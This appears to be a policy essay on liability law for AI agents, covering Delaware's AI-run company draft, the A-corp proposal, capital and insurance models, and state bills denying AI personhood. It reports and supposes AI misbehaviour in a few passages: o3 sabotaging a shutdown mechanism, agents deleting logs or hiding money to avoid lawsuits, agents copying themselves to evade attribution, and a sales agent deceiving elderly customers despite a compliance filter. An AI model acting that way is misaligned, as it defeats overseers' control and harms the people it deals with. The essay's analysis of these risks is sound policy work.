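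Spotlight Delaware reports that the state is also trying to remain the leading home for American companies after attacks from Elon Musk and others. When the investor Mark Cuban wrote in April 2026 that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency, Delaware Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the state's project.

These interests are a good reason not to let the Secretary of State set the minimum capital alone, though they do not make the supporters' argument wrong. The same official would chair the committee that approves AICs, and a high minimum would discourage the companies whose fees the state hopes to collect. The legislature could put a figure in the statute, or at least require one that rises with the harm an AIC could cause.

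### Critics in law schools and Congress

Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, a corporate law scholar, questions whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. The draft itself gives reasons for doubt. The duty to add capital could make the member pay for an accident, and a member that trains and monitors the agent could be liable for its own negligence. The draft makes Delaware law govern the member's liability, but a court in another state might apply its own law to protect a local victim.

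Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, made the opposite complaint. According to TechSpot, he told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed too generous and that nobody had justified it properly. Both criticisms can be right, because the shield would affect members differently. A large company might avoid AICs because it could not tell how much it would have to contribute after an accident, while a developer that used a thinly funded LLC as the member would risk much less. The draft could therefore attract mainly the owners who are least able to compensate victims.

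On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer to request documents about the plan, including details of safety assessments and the industry's involvement. A press release carried by Targeted News Service announced an investigation into the plan's "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". Comer also warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. Meyer's office told the technology site Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter.

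Comer's questions about transparency are reasonable because the draft would keep much of the trial confidential. But a federal restriction could be a clumsy response. If Congress worded it broadly, it might stop Delaware from creating AICs and other states from requiring AI companies to carry insurance.

Comer may not have long to pursue the matter. CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* (2026) reports that Democrat Robert Garcia is expected to chair the committee in the next Congress. Delaware's legislators will probably not receive the bill until 2027, and by the time they vote, Garcia could be running the federal inquiry or have dropped it.

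## The A-corp proposal and the capital an AI entity would need

Delaware's draft treats an AI agent as a single manager that a company can appoint and replace. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that agents will be much harder to identify, because they can copy themselves, pass work to other models and vanish when a task is finished. They propose a new legal entity, the A-corp (short for "algorithmic corporation"), which AI systems would run and humans would own with limited liability.

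The A-corp would make it easier to find the owner of an AI agent that causes harm, but it would do less to ensure that anyone can pay for the harm. In an economic model posted in November 2026, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains why requiring each AI entity to hold some capital may not solve this problem.

### Which AI did it?

The article opens with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and the logs link one decision to a copy nobody recognizes.

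To hold a person liable, a court would have to connect the agent's decision to whoever sent the agent. Arbel and colleagues call this connection "thin identity" and compare it to rules that make banks check who their customers are. Users whose agents might cause harm have a reason to keep the connection hard to trace, since they are safer if nobody can find them. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

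"Thick identity" means dividing AI systems into stable units that each pursue a consistent set of goals, so that the law can penalize the unit that caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs this too, because owners cannot watch every decision an agent makes. They imagine a legal system in which only Walmart could be liable for a murder committed by one of its workers. The worker, who could most easily prevent the murder, would have no legal reason to do so.

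They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not stop Betty. If the twins share a goal and do not mind which of them achieves it, punishing either one alone is useless, and the law has to penalize both. Copies of an AI model could be like the twins in either case, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

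### How an A-corp would work

A human owner would register the A-corp and disclose the ownership. A sale of the A-corp would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land. After registration, the owner would give an AI manager a private key, a secret code that proves an instruction comes from the company. Whoever holds the key could spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.

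The manager could also issue tokens that carry narrower powers. One copy might be able to spend up to $100, while another could view network settings but not change them. A bank or supplier would check each token against a public registry in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. Investigators could later trace a purchase to the copy that made it, and from there to the A-corp and its owner.

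Anything an AI system did under the A-corp's identity would count as the A-corp's own act. This would be better for victims than ordinary employment law, which sometimes lets a company escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of their job. An A-corp could not blame a rogue copy, because the copy would have no separate legal existence.

The reverse rule is more worrying. According to Arbel and colleagues, the A-corp has legally "done nothing" without the right credentials. That works for a transfer, which a bank can refuse, but a pedestrian can't check a delivery robot's credentials before it hits them. A statute would need to make the A-corp responsible for whatever its machines do, with or without credentials.

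Arbel and colleagues do not expect people to use A-corps widely enough by choice. Accident victims cannot insist on dealing with a registered agent, and some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with. They therefore think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to register, and require businesses to check them. One possible penalty is joint liability for businesses that fail to check, which would give some victims a second defendant.

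Much of this would be possible without creating a new legal person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that agency law, employers' liability and the rules on electronic contracts already let courts attribute an AI system's conduct to people and companies. These rules only help a victim who can find the right person or company, and the registry would help victims do that. A legislature could instead require every agent to carry a credential that identifies its user, and leave the user fully liable.

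### Limited liability for the owners

Arbel and colleagues would give A-corp owners limited liability, as company law does by default. They point out that an owner could still lose everything they had put into the A-corp, and that existing law would often impose liability beyond that. An owner who ordered a wrongful act would be liable for it, as would anyone who carelessly built the AI system. Agency law would bind an owner who authorized the A-corp to negotiate on their behalf. A court could pierce the veil if the owner underfunded the A-corp, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud.

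These exceptions leave out accidents that no human could practicably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues argue that making the owner pay for those would not deter anything and might seem unfair. But an owner who cannot foresee a particular accident still decides which model to use, how many robots to send out and whether to use them at all. Liability for every accident would give the owner a reason to make those choices carefully and would compensate the victim.

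Arbel and colleagues also hope that limited liability will encourage people to register. That makes sense while registration is voluntary, but they expect the law to require it eventually, and owners would then no longer need an incentive. Arbel and colleagues would accept wider veil piercing, or even unlimited liability, if experience shows that owners should pay more.

Under the A-corp proposal, courts would pierce the corporate veil readily, because AI systems are opaque and new entities are easy to create. American courts would have to change their approach, since thin funding alone was not enough to pierce the veil in *Walkovszky*, which the article cites. The proposal also sets no minimum capital and does not require insurance, so a judge would have no figure to compare an A-corp's funding with.

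### Would losing money deter an AI agent?

The proposal's most original claim is that an A-corp would give its AI managers a reason to obey the law. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp that pays damages has less of both. A capable agent should therefore avoid causing harm that leads to a lawsuit, even if it is not conscious, does not fear punishment and does not care about the law.

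The same need for resources would make a manager careful about sharing its key, because another AI system could spend the A-corp's money on its own, different goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and stop operating. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with consistent goals, which would create thick identity without anyone having to count the copies.

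Damages will deter an agent only if its goals last longer than a lawsuit. If a pedestrian's claim takes two years and the agent's task is to deliver parcels until Friday, the judgment will come too late to affect that task. The agent must also expect the victim to trace the accident to its A-corp and win. Finally, the A-corp must have enough to lose. This is the same judgment-proof problem that arises with owners, except that the agent is now the one who may not be deterred.

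Arbel and colleagues say their scheme can handle copies of an AI that care about one another if they are all in the same A-corp. But suppose 100 copies with a shared goal each run a separate A-corp with the same amount of money. If one A-corp loses everything in a lawsuit, the group still has 99% of its resources. To deter the copies, a court would have to treat them like the twins with a shared goal and penalize them together, even if the A-corps had different owners.

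The human owner could also weaken the incentive by taking out the profits. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead let its AI systems use some of the money for their own goals, as a kind of salary. Two of them, Salib and Goldstein (2026), argue more broadly for private-law rights for AI systems in the *Virginia Law Review*, saying these would let humans and AI systems make repeated small deals that benefit both sides. An agent with its own money would have more to lose in a lawsuit. It could also pay for projects that no human had chosen.

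The evidence for the incentive claim is thin. Arbel and colleagues point out that AI agents already adapt to obstacles such as slow hardware or missing tools, and that even bacteria change course in response to food and toxins. They also built an online simulation that lets readers change the legal incentives and see how language models respond. A model that responds to a penalty in a simulation may still fail to account for liability during another task, or misjudge its chance of getting caught.

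They also cite experiments in which models resisted shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial tests. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after a warning that they would never run again. This suggests that some models will act to keep operating, as the theory requires. However, o3 did so by disabling the mechanism, and an agent facing a lawsuit might similarly delete its logs or move its money instead of driving more carefully.

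The argument from survival has a similar weakness, because an A-corp can keep its money, and so stay in business, by hiding accidents. The process would also take time, and every A-corp that failed because of a large judgment would leave someone without full compensation. The threat of damages would probably work better on a well-funded agent with a long-term business and a reputation to protect than on the small, disposable entities that a careless owner would prefer.

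### A hundred robots in twenty companies

Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) explains that Zucca models personhood for those small entities as a grant of limited liability and separate assets, and examines when the people involved would still take efficient care, meaning every precaution worth its cost. One problem is that an owner can divide a business among many AI entities, because they cost almost nothing to create.

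Suppose the law requires $50,000 of capital for every delivery robot, and one owner has 100 robots. (The figures in this and the following examples are assumptions, not Zucca's.) If a single company runs them all, it has $5 million and can fully compensate a pedestrian who suffers $1 million of harm. If each robot has its own company, the owner has still put up $5 million in total, but the pedestrian can collect only the $50,000 held by the company whose robot caused the harm.

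The owner can get most of this benefit with only twenty companies. If each has five robots and $250,000, the pedestrian still goes without three-quarters of the compensation. Zucca finds that even entities with a few units each preserve most of the liability shield.

Splitting the business also makes precautions less attractive. If each robot has a 1% chance per year of causing such an accident, the owner of the single company expects to lose about $10,000 a year per robot and would pay $4,000 to remove the risk. With twenty companies, the expected loss falls to about $2,500 per robot, so the owner would skip the precaution.

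Arbel and colleagues consider a version of this problem in a footnote. They think registration and capital costs would discourage owners from creating an A-corp for every copy of an agent, and that having so many would make the business hard to run. They point out that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This fairly answers the worry about millions of A-corps, but an owner who wants a liability shield may need only twenty. AI agents could handle much of the extra paperwork, and the capital would still belong to the owner's companies if nothing went wrong.

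The ease of creating new identities is also a problem for proposals to give each AI agent its own fund. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) discusses a "digital peculium", a modern version of the fund that a Roman slave managed, backed by registered capital or insurance. It also discusses AI agents' lack of "identity friction". If an owner can easily replace an agent with a new one, a victim may be left with a claim against an empty fund.

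### When every robot has the same defect

Zucca's next problem arises even if nobody splits up a business. Suppose 100 owners each have one company with $50,000, and all the companies use the same AI model. If a defect in the model causes $1 million of harm through each company, the victims lose $100 million. The companies have only $5 million between them, so $95 million goes unpaid.

Pooling money normally helps cover rare accidents. If 100 companies each had an independent 1% chance per year of causing $1 million of harm, total harm would average $1 million a year. A shared fund of $5 million would fall short only if six or more companies had accidents in the same year, which would happen in about one year in 1,900.

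Now suppose there is a 1% chance per year that the shared defect causes an accident at all 100 companies. The average harm is still $1 million a year, but it comes as a single $100 million loss about once a century. The same $5 million fund would cover 5% of it. Making each company responsible for the others would not help much either, because they would all be insolvent at once.

Deployers can do little about a defect inside the model, so the developer's incentives matter most. Zucca concludes that under current liability rules a developer bears only a small fraction of the harm caused by defects in its models. The new Product Liability Directive may increase that fraction in the EU.

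### The comparison with securitization

Zucca compares the arrangement to a securitization, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. A lender that passes on all the risk has little reason to check whether borrowers can repay, so EU and US rules generally require someone on the selling side, often the original lender, to keep at least 5% of the risk.

In this comparison, the AI developer is the lender and the victims are investors with senior claims. Senior investors lose money only after others have absorbed the first losses, just as victims go unpaid only after the companies' capital runs out. But investors can study the loans and demand a better price or refuse to buy, while a pedestrian can do none of this and receives nothing in return for bearing the risk.

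If the developer had to cover 5% of the unpaid $95 million, it would owe $4.75 million and the victims would still be short by $90.25 million. Zucca finds that efficient care would require the developer to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. Copying the 5% figure into AI law would therefore achieve very little, though the rule may still be right for loans, where it serves a different purpose.

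If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, Zucca would go further and make the developer bear the full $100 million. This is probably because deployers will pay more for a safer model only if they can tell that it is safer. If they cannot, their potential losses put no pressure on the developer. But if the developer paid for everything, including harm made worse by deployers' misuse, deployers would lose their reason to be careful.

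### A 1-in-500 failure and the 99.5% standard

A regulator might try to solve the problem by requiring enough capital to cover losses in all but the most extreme years. EU regulation, for example, generally requires insurers to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of absorbing their losses over the next year.

Suppose the shared defect has a 1-in-500 (0.2%) chance per year of causing the $100 million loss. If this were an insurer's only risk, the insurer could meet the 99.5% standard without holding any capital for it, because there would be no loss in 99.8% of years. The expected harm is still $200,000 a year, and the chance of at least one such failure over ten years is about 2%.

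An insurer would normally face ordinary accidents as well. If each of the 100 robots had a separate 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, the standard would require about $4 million for those accidents alone. Adding the shared defect would raise the figure only to about $5 million.

The standard also rewards safety work unevenly. If the chance of the shared failure were 1 in 150, an insurer that covered nothing else would need the full $100 million. Reducing the chance to 1 in 250 would cut the requirement to zero. Reducing it further, to 1 in 5,000, would prevent another $380,000 of expected harm a year but would not lower the requirement. This is why Zucca warns that a solvency standard can leave the prevention of rare, shared failures almost entirely unrewarded.

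### What insurers will cover

Insurance suits ordinary robot accidents much better than minimum capital does. A company could insure against a 1% annual chance of $1 million of harm for a little over $10,000 a year, instead of setting aside the whole $1 million. The insurer could also charge more for a dangerous model, which would give the owner a reason to choose a safer one.

However, an insurer that covered all 100 companies would take on the $100 million risk. It could limit its exposure by insuring companies that use different models, but that is hard if a few developers supply most of the market. It might also cap the total it pays for any one defect or refuse to cover AI at all.

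Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for use from January 2026 under which general liability policies exclude harm arising from generative AI. Whether a clause applied to a robot accident would depend on its wording and on how the robot worked. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London also began to back specialist policies from the start-up Armilla that pay for some losses when AI tools perform badly.

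A legislature that makes insurance compulsory therefore has to check what the policies exclude. Insurance on a robot is of little use to a pedestrian it injures if the policy excludes harm caused by the AI system that steered it.

### Zucca's conditions and the A-corp

Zucca does not reject limited liability for AI entities. The model finds that it can be compatible with efficient care on three conditions:

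- The law adds together the liability of entities under common control.
- Developers are liable for harm that defects in their models cause, and hold enough capital to pay for it.
- Regulators judge capital rules by the incentives they create, as well as by whether entities stay solvent.

The A-corp comes closest to meeting the condition on common control. Its registry would show who owned each A-corp, so a victim could find out that twenty of them had the same owner. But the proposal does not make those A-corps pay one another's debts, so the victim would have to ask a court to treat them as one business, as John Walkovszky did with the ten taxi companies. A legislature could add that rule in a sentence or two. The pedestrian with $1 million of injuries could then collect from all twenty companies to recover the full amount.

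The proposal mostly leaves developers' liability to existing law. A developer that negligently creates a harmful system would remain liable if the victim can prove the negligence. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a victim use the way a product failed as evidence of a defect. This would make negligence easier to prove, but it would not guarantee that the developer had $95 million.

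Requiring developers to hold capital would be hardest on those that release open-source models. They may earn nothing from an A-corp that uses their model, and may not know the A-corp exists. A legislature could exempt them and require the deployer to insure against defects in the model instead. Deployers would then have a reason to prefer models whose developers can pay damages. Without that insurance, the exemption would leave people harmed by a free model with only the A-corp's assets to claim against.

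The A-corp proposal has no capital rule to which Zucca's last condition could be applied. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to hold different amounts of capital and businesses to avoid those that could not pay for the damage they might cause. They acknowledge that a pedestrian cannot choose which A-corps to avoid, but they propose compulsory registration as the remedy. Registration would let the pedestrian find out whom to sue, but it would not require the A-corp to have any money. Delaware's draft is stronger here because it at least requires an AIC to have enough capital for its business.

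## Bills that deny AI personhood and put liability on companies

Since 2022, four US states have passed laws that exclude AI from legal personhood, and legislators in at least eight others have proposed such laws. Sponsors often argue that companies should not be able to blame their software for the harm it does. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said it would keep people from using AI to "avoid accountability under our laws", according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026).

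A ban on AI personhood prevents one kind of liability shield, in which the AI system owes the damages and its maker does not. But a ban alone does not make anyone else liable, and an owner can still put an AI system in charge of a company with almost no money. Some of the bills also try to address both problems.

### The four enacted laws

In 2022, Idaho passed the first law denying AI personhood. *Personhood Status* (Idaho Legislature, 2023), a section of the state code, provides that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". Utah followed in 2024 with a law under which public bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI systems (Utah Legislature, 2024). *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (Utah Legislature, 2026) defines these bodies to include the courts and the Legislature.

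In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) describes both laws as reactions to efforts to extend personhood, including campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. Neither law was mainly about AI. The Idaho law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves, and brothels staffed by robots.

North Dakota and Tennessee only changed the definition of "person". The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, which took effect in April 2023, says that "person" in the state code "does not include" artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements". Liebman notes that the original bill would have denied personhood to corporations as well. Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine", according to the summary on FastDemocracy,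 a site that tracks legislation.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts all four laws as bans, but Liebman is right to treat North Dakota's differently. North Dakota's law is a definition that governs how judges read the word "person" in other statutes. Utah's law goes further and forbids judges to recognize an AI system as a legal person, but a later legislature could repeal it.

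These laws change little for victims today, because AI systems were not legal persons before the laws passed. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot in Boise still has to find a person or company to sue and prove carelessness or a defect. According to AI Frontiers, the laws mainly stop judges from recognizing AI personhood on their own initiative, which no American court seems close to doing.

Utah's law could even make it harder for a victim to get compensation. Suppose another state made delivery robots legal persons and required each to carry insurance, and one of them injured someone in Utah. A Utah court could not recognize the robot as a defendant, so the victim might have to sue in the other state to collect the insurance money. An animal rights group has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it interferes with the powers of the courts, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according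 to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

### Bills that have not become law

Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's ban 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). President Trump had issued an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI, but Maynard did not think his bills conflicted with it.

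Missouri came closer to passing a much more ambitious law. A House committee merged two bills and approved the result 10–0, and another committee vote on 30 March was 9–0, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The state Senate passed its own version on 6 May, but a House committee voted against it six days later, according to FastDemocracy. On the day of that vote, the technology trade group NetChoice complained of "impossible compliance standards" in its *Testimony in Opposition to Missouri SB 1012* (2026). All the versions died when the session ended. Ungovr, another tracking site, attributes the failure of Missouri's AI bills to pressure from the Trump administration and concern about losing nearly $900 million in federal money for rural broadband.

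Ohio's House Bill 469 is very similar to Missouri's bill. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025. It will lapse at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass the bill first, and passage now looks very unlikely.

Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). Camuel announced the proposal in September 2026, when the legislature was not in session. It is aimed at people who commit crimes with AI, so it would do little for an accident victim who wants compensation.

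### Missouri's rules on who pays

The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, the official summary of one of the two merged bills, begins, like the others, with a ban on AI personhood. The bill then makes any harm an AI system causes "the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", whether they used it properly or misused it. Developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects in the design, construction or instructions. Nobody can avoid liability by blaming the AI system alone, or by labelling it "aligned" or "ethically trained".

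It is unclear whether the rule for owners and users imposes strict liability. Its wording suggests that it does, but under another provision an owner's failure to supervise an AI system properly "may constitute negligence", which a victim would not need to prove if liability were strict. A court could read the rule as only preventing owners and users from escaping liability by blaming the AI system. The victim of an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented might then recover nothing.

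The most unusual part of the bill concerns veil piercing. After serious harm from an AI system, judges could make parent companies, controlling entities or "key stakeholders" answer for it directly in any of these situations:

- Someone intentionally gave an AI-related subsidiary, shell company or limited liability entity too little capital, to avoid paying damages.
- Someone used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for the harm.
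- A parent or key stakeholder directly controlled decisions about the AI's development, deployment or risks while trying to shield itself through layers of companies.

The bill does not mention domination of the company, sloppy records or mixed bank accounts, which are factors in the usual American tests for piercing the corporate veil. This omission would help victims, since an AI-run company may keep faultless records.

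The rule on capital would be a real change, because deliberate underfunding could be enough by itself to pierce the veil. But intent is hard to prove. Judge Keating's test in the New York taxi case depended on whether the company had enough capital, which a victim can often work out from its accounts and accident record. Under Missouri's bill, the victim would also have to show that the owner underfunded the company deliberately. This would make an owner who never considered accidents harder to hold liable than one who had discussed them in writing.

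The rule on corporate structures in Missouri's bill is too broad. Almost every subsidiary deflects some liability from its parent, often on purpose, as when Cape Industries reorganized its American business. Read literally, the rule would end limited liability for any group that puts its AI work in a separate company. Judges would probably avoid that result by requiring some deception, since "deflect" appears beside "misrepresent" and "obscure", but the rule would then add little to what courts already do about fraud.

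The rule on direct control is the most promising because it covers control of the AI as well as control of the company. In the example of the developer with ten robot companies, each holding $50,000, the pedestrian has a $2 million judgment against one of them. If the developer trained the agents and ran them on its own servers, the pedestrian could prove control from the developer's records. An ordinary negligence claim against the developer would also require proof of carelessness. Under this rule, the pedestrian would instead have to prove that the developer was trying to shield itself, and the developer could then owe the unpaid $1.95 million.

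A developer that used only one company might object that there were no "layers" to pierce. Like English law, the rule also makes it risky for a parent company to get involved in safety decisions. Missouri's bill partly offsets this by requiring owners to oversee any AI system that could affect people's safety, so an owner that ignored its robots would also risk liability.

Under the bill, a court "may" hold these people accountable, so the decision would have been up to the judge. A legislature that wanted certainty could have required the parent company to pay whatever the subsidiary could not.

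### How Ohio reverses the test

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* lists nearly the same three situations but uses them to limit veil piercing. Parents, controlling entities and key stakeholders are not liable through veil piercing for violations of the new law "unless" the claimant proves one of the three.

This could leave some victims worse off. Suppose an owner ignores the company's separate existence and pays personal bills from its account, but did not set it up to avoid liability. An Ohio court might pierce the veil under its ordinary test, but the bill would forbid this for a claim based on the new law. The victim might keep the ordinary test by suing for common-law negligence instead, since the bill's limit covers only violations of its own provisions.

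The Ohio bill's definition of "owner" could matter more than its veil-piercing clause. It includes any person or company that "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over an AI system". The developer of the ten robots would be an owner even though separate companies held the robots. If the developer also "directed or employed" the AI, the bill would make it responsible for the harm without veil piercing. But another clause makes developers liable only for defects, and the bill does not explain which rule applies to a company that is both owner and developer.

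### Could an AI still run a company?

Denying an AI system legal personhood does not necessarily stop it from managing a company, which is already a legal person. AI Frontiers points out that the enacted laws do not address AI-managed companies, and suggests that people might use them to test whether legal incentives affect how AI agents behave.

A clause in Idaho's law preserves the status of business entities that the state recognized before 1 July 2022. Liebman cites a 2024 article in which Linda Halsey argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" run by AI. The conflict seems avoidable, because the company would be the person and the AI only its manager. Delaware's AIC would be a harder case in Idaho because no such entity existed in 2022, so the clause might not cover it.

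Utah's ban likewise applies to AI itself, not to a company that uses it. The definitions in North Dakota and Tennessee could have an indirect effect, because an AI system cannot formally manage a company if the company statute requires a manager to be a "person". But a founder could appoint a human manager and write an operating agreement that obliges the manager to do whatever the software decides, much as in Shawn Bayern's technique. Tennessee's sponsors had mentioned AI-powered robots serving as chief executives, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), yet their law does not expressly forbid the practice.

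The Missouri and Ohio bills would void the appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager, or to a "similar role", in any legal entity. A company could probably still comply by having a human manager approve every decision the software made, because neither bill sets a minimum for human judgment. The company would also keep its limited liability, subject to the rules on piercing the corporate veil.

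Voiding the appointment could also hurt people who do business with the company. If an AI manager ordered $80,000 of batteries and the company did not want to pay, the company might argue that nobody with authority had signed the contract. Existing rules protect suppliers who reasonably believed the manager had authority, but the legislature could simply have bound the company to whatever its AI manager agreed to.

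### Treating AI as a product

Another approach treats an AI system as a product and holds its manufacturer liable, as the EU's new directive does. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) summarizes a model bill for American states. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, wants states to apply their existing product liability laws to the most powerful AI models. The bill would cover general-purpose models trained with 10²⁶ computing operations that could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled.

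The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The developer could not argue in its defense that the model "acted on its own". Distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable with the developer, and each one's share would depend on its contribution to the harm. Contracts that shifted a developer's liability to other businesses would be void.

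The victim would still have to prove that the model was defective under state law. For a design defect, many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless. The bill lists factors for judges to consider, including the model's human controls, its security and how thoroughly the developer tested it.

The bill's advantage is that it lets victims claim against companies with money. In the case of a hundred robot companies sharing one defective model, victims could claim the unpaid $95 million from the developer. But the bill excludes single-task tools and less powerful models, so it would not help a pedestrian hit by a robot running a small navigation model.

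New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 covers all chatbots, including those used for customer service. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that it would apply to developers and to businesses that distribute chatbots or make them available. They would have a duty to ensure that using a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user", and could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care, which is a stricter standard than the Future of Life Institute's. Users could sue for their actual damages and legal costs.

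The duty is owed to users, so someone harmed by a user with a chatbot's help might have no claim under it. A committee approved the bill 5–1 in October 2026, with one abstention, and it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November. Like the model bill, this bill would not make a provider's owners pay if the provider ran out of money.

### Is it too early for a ban?

AI Frontiers argues that a ban on AI personhood rules out a possible remedy before anyone has tested it. If an AI agent causes harm on its own initiative, a victim may be unable to show that any person or company was at fault. If the agent were a legal person, the victim could sue it for its own assets. This might provide some compensation and, as the A-corp's supporters also argue, give the agent a reason to obey the law.

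A legislature could fill the gap in fault-based liability without granting AI legal personality, by making deployers strictly liable. AI Frontiers mentions strict liability as a possible solution for today's language models. It also accepts that personality could reduce human accountability if legislators wrote the law badly, and that current language models probably should not have it. It therefore argues mostly for keeping the option open for later systems.

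In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, John Ehrett (2026) argues for resisting AI personhood, predicting that it would make AI companies harder to hold liable, including for careless design. He wants legislators and courts to reaffirm that product liability law applies to AI. His prediction is plausible for a statute that makes the AI system responsible and leaves its maker's position unclear, as the European Parliament's 2017 resolution did.

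However, one of Ehrett's examples shows how little a ban on AI personhood might achieve. After a teenager's suicide, his parents sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had been using. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. Ehrett thinks a company could present such output as its own speech. That defence relies on the company's legal personality, not the chatbot's, so a ban would not stop it.

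The Regulatory Review suggests a sensible compromise in which a ban on AI personhood would expire after ten years unless the legislature renewed it. While the ban was in force, companies could not shift blame onto an AI system with legal personality. If it lapsed, AI systems would still not become legal persons automatically. For liability, though, whether the ban is permanent or temporary matters much less than whether the same law requires someone to pay for the harm AI systems cause.

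### Attribution without personhood

California has already passed a narrower law, AB 316, signed in October 2025. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and the share of fault. The law does not create strict liability, so a careful developer may still owe nothing. It does not mention personhood, but it blocks the excuse that worries the sponsors of the bans.

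Lee and colleagues also describe a 2026 paper on "phantom agents" in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay separate an AI system's legal status from attribution, the question of who answers for what it does. Courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds, and Gervais and Nay think courts can also treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without making it a person. They would use that conduct to assign responsibility to others rather than to the AI.

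They propose five things for a court to consider:

- how far the system went beyond its instructions
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where the deployer used it, and on whom

Suppose an AI sales agent keeps telling elderly customers that an investment is guaranteed, even after a compliance filter blocks the claim several times. The agent's persistence and the customers' vulnerability would support treating the deception as intentional, even though no employee ordered it. The factors help less in deciding whether the developer or the deployer should be liable for it, and no court has adopted them as a test.

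In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) focus on tracing harm to particular people. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other agents that reproduce protected material on a large scale. The user gave a harmless instruction, and the developer can claim to have built a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang would examine the system's goals, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as evidence of what the people behind it intended, foresaw and neglected. They would then map the links between those people and the agents to divide the blame. This might work well in a lawsuit with good records and expensive experts, but a pedestrian whose leg was broken by a robot would be better off with a simple rule that the robot's operator pays.

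### Duties without rights

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes imposing legal duties on AI agents without giving them any rights. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and an AI agent that owes no duties cannot commit one. If the agent had duties, it could commit a tort, and the business using it could be liable as it would be for an employee.

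A legislature could get a similar result by asking whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a human had done it. The institute accepts that this would be easier to introduce but expects it to work less well as AI agents become less like people. For example, if an agent talked to hundreds of customers at once or erased its own memory, a jury would struggle to decide what a reasonable human would have done in its place. The comparison would also fail for any new law that applied only to AI agents, because a human could not break it.

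The proposal would not create a liability shield as long as the business was vicariously liable when the agent breached its duties. An agent with no rights could not own a fund, so a victim would have to collect from someone else. A statute could create a shield if it imposed duties on the agent and let the business treat them as a replacement for its own.

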